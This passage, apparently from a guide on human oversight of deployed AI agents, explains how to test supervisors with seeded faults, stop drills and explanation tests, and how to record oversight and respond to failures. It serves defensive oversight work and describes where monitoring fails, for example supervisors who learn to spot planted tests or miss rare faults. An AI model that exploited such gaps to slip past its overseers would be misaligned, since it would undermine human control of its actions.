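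*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, which moved them closer to supervisor B, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

Seeding can counteract some of this. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 81 students searched for two rare targets, a T and an O, among similar letters. The researchers then added 50 extra screens, 80% containing one target and 20% the other. On the ordinary screens, students' detection of the frequently seeded target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while their detection of the other barely changed. In an earlier experiment, a target that the researchers never seeded got no benefit.

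A deployer that keeps planting old photographs as test faults may train its supervisors to find little else. It needs to plant a wide range of faults, drawn from past incidents, near misses and the vendor's tests, along with some that nobody has seen before.

There is less evidence from working conditions. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the test images detected more threats than those that had not, but performance data on the system are classified. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people check each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a version of seeding that increased both hits and false alarms. All these studies concern images, and reading an AI agent's decisions is a different task, so the effects may differ in size, but the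 reason for testing supervisors still applies.

Supervisors should learn the correct answer after each seeded fault, because this feedback reminds them that faults exist. This is compatible with Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback after every decision makes people more reluctant to report rare targets. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there.

### Planting faults without doing harm

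The insurer could plant faults in its review queue like this:

1. Someone outside the supervisors' team takes a closed claim, changes the names and policy number, and writes a faulty decision for it.
2. An engineer gives the claim a hidden mark, and the payment system refuses anything that carries the mark. The engineer tests this block before planting anything.
3. The claim enters the queue at a random time, among real claims and a few sound but surprising ones.
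4. Once the supervisor has decided, the screen reveals the test and points out the fault.
5. At the end of the day the engineer removes every planted claim, including from the data that the insurer uses for statistics or sends to the vendor.

A hospital has to be more careful with these tests, because a false alert on a real patient's record could take a nurse away from someone who needs help, and a falsely reassuring score could delay treatment. It should use invented patients or replay old cases on a separate screen.

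Spreading planted faults out works better than planting many at once. People find a larger share of faults when faults are common, so a week with 30 planted faults will make supervisors look better than they are in an ordinary week. Planting one a day takes six working weeks to reach 30, but it tests supervisors under nearly normal conditions.

### How many faults are enough

If a supervisor catches all *n* seeded faults, we can be 95% confident that their miss rate is below about 3/*n*. A supervisor who misses a share *p* of all faults has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of catching *n* in a row. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so a supervisor with a higher miss rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time.

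| Seeded faults, all caught | Miss rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A test with 30 faults can't reliably distinguish a supervisor who misses one fault in a thousand from one who misses one in twenty, because the second would still catch all 30 about 21% of the time. If a supervisor catches all 30, the upper limit on their miss rate is about 10%, at 95% confidence. If they miss one, the limit rises to about 15%.

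The calculation assumes that:

- the seeded faults are as hard to notice as real ones, and of the same kinds
- each fault has the same chance of slipping through, whatever happened to the others
- supervisors behave as they would without a test
- neither the system nor the supervisors change during the test

The first assumption is the weakest, because testers can plant only the kinds of faults that someone has imagined. The result also applies only to the people who took the test. If five supervisors split 30 faults evenly, a perfect score is some evidence about the team's average, but each person has faced only six. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling a lot of data, from a large and representative set of images, before judging an individual screener.

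### Staff who learn to spot the tests

Supervisors may learn to recognise planted faults, for example because the invented customers have unusually tidy names or the tests always arrive on Tuesday mornings. Colleagues may also warn one another. Supervisors could then score well on tests while missing real faults, and the deployer would be worse off than with no score because it would trust the supervisors more.

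Airport screeners know that their system inserts false threats, but the method still works as long as they can't tell which threats are false. To check this with its own supervisors, a deployer can occasionally ask them to guess which faults were planted. If they do better than chance, the deployer needs new planted faults. Building tests from real claims and giving each supervisor different tests make planted faults harder to tell from real ones.

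A second check is to compare supervisors' scores on planted faults with their record on real faults that turn up later, for instance in an audit. If they caught 95% of the planted faults but only 60% of the real ones, the deployer should believe the lower figure. This check is slow because the deployer will usually have few real faults to count.

The deployer can learn from a failed test even if the supervisors knew they were being tested. A supervisor who can't find a fault while looking for one is unlikely to find it during routine work.

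Seeding faults may lead a supervisor who suspects a test to dismiss a real emergency, so supervisors must treat every fault as real until the screen shows that it was a test.

### Timed stop drills

Supervisors may notice a fault but not have time to understand it and react before it does harm. Manheim and Homewood list this among the ways supervision fails. A stop drill measures the gap between how quickly harm arrives and how quickly supervisors can respond. The drill can be much smaller than Tyler Capital's simulated disaster.

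A drill should measure the time from the first visible sign of trouble until the system can do no more harm. Many drills start with an instruction to stop the system, which leaves out the slowest part, deciding what an alert means. At both Tyler Capital and OpenAI, people lost most of the time making that decision.

Suppose the insurer runs a drill on a Sunday in which a test copy of the agent starts paying claims twice:

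| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| First double payment to alert | 6 |
| Alert to someone reading it | 9 |
| Reading it to deciding to stop | 22 |
| Decision to the agent pausing | 3 |
| Pause to the bank holding payments already sent | 10 |
| Total | 50 |

If the agent duplicates 40 payments an hour, averaging £600 each, the insurer loses £24,000 an hour. An insurer willing to lose £10,000 has 25 minutes to respond, half the time the drill took. A rule to pause first and investigate afterwards might cut the decision to two minutes, but the full response would still take 30 minutes. It would be hard to save the other five minutes by having people work faster, but an automatic pause after five duplicate payments would limit the loss to about £3,000.

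When harm accelerates, each minute of delay adds more damage than the last. If the damage doubles every ten minutes, it grows 32-fold in 50 minutes, and acting ten minutes sooner halves the total.

The insurer should judge itself by its slowest shift rather than its average shift. It should also run an occasional drill on the live system at a quiet hour, because a pause button that works on a test copy may not work on the live system. The drill should end with a restart and a count of every claim that was in progress.

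Some systems have no obvious safe way to stop. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a 2025 seminar where a group encountered this problem while discussing software that matches applicants to jobs. Switching such software off stops new errors, but it may also leave applicants waiting for an answer. A drill forces the deployer to decide beforehand who will deal with those applicants.

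### Explanation tests

Manheim and Homewood argue that supervisors generally need to understand a system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. Asking supervisors to predict the system's behavior is a better test of this understanding than asking them to describe it, because predictions are harder to fake. Asking whether they understand the system is a poor test, and so is asking them to explain it, since a confident supervisor can recite the manual.

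In the first half of the test, the supervisor sees perhaps 20 new cases and predicts in writing what the system will do with each. Someone then runs the cases through a test copy of the system, several times each if its answers vary. If the insurer's agent sends 55% of claims for immediate payment, a person who always predicts immediate payment will get about 11 of 20 ordinary claims right. The test should therefore include plenty of cases where the obvious guess is wrong, such as a broker's summary that leaves out a date.

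In the second half, supervisors predict what an intervention will cause. They might be asked what happens to a half-processed claim when someone pauses the agent, or who gets the extra work if the insurer makes the fraud check stricter. Such a question might have revealed that Patriot crews did not know what readying a launcher would do. The correct answers should again come from the test copy, because the runbook may be wrong.

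Giving the vendor's engineers the same test can show whether more training would help the supervisors. If the engineers predict 18 cases correctly and the supervisors predict 12, the handoff probably left out something the engineers could still teach. If the engineers also get only 12, nobody understands the system well enough to predict it, and more training is unlikely to help. The deployer then has to rely more on limits that work without prediction, such as a cap on payments.

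Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that understanding is difficult to turn into a testable standard, and a test of 20 predictions doesn't provide one. But a deployer can repeat the test after every update and see whether the score falls.

### Recording the supervision and the results

Manheim and Homewood propose a form with seven fields for documenting each method of supervision. Here it describes one method at the insurer:

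| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Oversight or control | A claims clerk checks flagged claims and can pause the agent |
| Time-scope and type | While the agent runs; human control |
| Purpose and risks mitigated | Payments based on old photographs; duplicate payments |
| Human involvement | One clerk per shift decides each flagged claim; a senior handler takes doubtful ones |
| Feasibility conditions | The clerk has time to read each flag; flagged payments wait for a decision; the pause works at weekends |
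| Failure modes | The filter misses a fault; the clerk approves without reading; an update changes what faults look like |
| Review plan | One seeded fault a day; a stop drill every quarter; an explanation test after each update |

The fifth and sixth fields are the most useful because they specify what the insurer should test. The form also exposes gaps. For example, nothing in this one would stop an injury claim from reaching the agent by mistake, so that risk needs its own method and form.

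For deployers with no better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If clerks see 60% of faulty claims, notice 80% of the faults in them and correct 90% of those, the insurer corrects 43% of all faults. If the clerks noticed every fault in the claims they saw, that would rise only to 54%, while a filter that showed them 90% of faulty claims would raise it to 65%. To measure coverage, the insurer has to plant some faults before the filter, because faults planted in the clerks' queue measure only detection.

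Manheim and Homewood also adapt a maturity model from Microsoft, which grades an organisation's supervision on five levels:

1. The team has not defined its risks and does not measure whether its controls work.
2. It has a patchy view of the risks, and its methods miss some of the most important ones.
3. It publishes an accurate account of risks and methods but does not monitor every important risk.
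4. It matches risks with suitable measures and publishes them, but only for some stages of the system's life or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
5. It covers all the appropriate risks it has identified and those that others have disclosed in similar systems, publishes its measures before even internal use, and watches for new uses and unknown risks.

The model suits AI developers better than a small insurer, which may have good reasons not to publish its weaknesses. It also assesses a company's process more than its supervisors' ability, so a company could reach a high level even if its supervisors would miss half the faults. An auditor should therefore ask for test results along with the level.

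### After a failed test

The deployer should set the pass mark and the consequences before the test, when nobody yet has a result to defend. It shouldn't demand perfection. If the pass mark is 30 out of 30, a supervisor who misses only one fault in twenty will fail 79% of the time. After a clear failure, the deployer should first reduce the possible harm, for example by having a second person check large payments, and then find out why people failed.

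Retraining makes sense when some supervisors pass and others don't, or when the vendor's engineers can predict what the supervisors can't. The next test has to use new faults, since people will remember the old ones. If everyone misses the same fault, the screen may be obscuring it, and the insurer should fix the screen before blaming the staff.

When supervisors' failures cluster in one kind of case, it is quicker to narrow what the agent is used for. If supervisors can't recognise bad decisions on claims written by brokers, people can handle those claims, and the supervisors can still oversee the agent on claims that customers write themselves.

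If supervisors generally keep failing the tests, the deployer should use its right to hand the system back, provided that the builders can pass the tests its own staff failed. Handing it back won't help if the builders also take 50 minutes to stop the agent.

Shutdown is the right response when neither side can catch serious faults or stop the system before it does unacceptable harm, and no automatic limit or narrower use would make up for that. The system should also be shut down temporarily if its stop control fails a drill. Someone other than the manager whose targets depend on the system should have the authority to order a shutdown.
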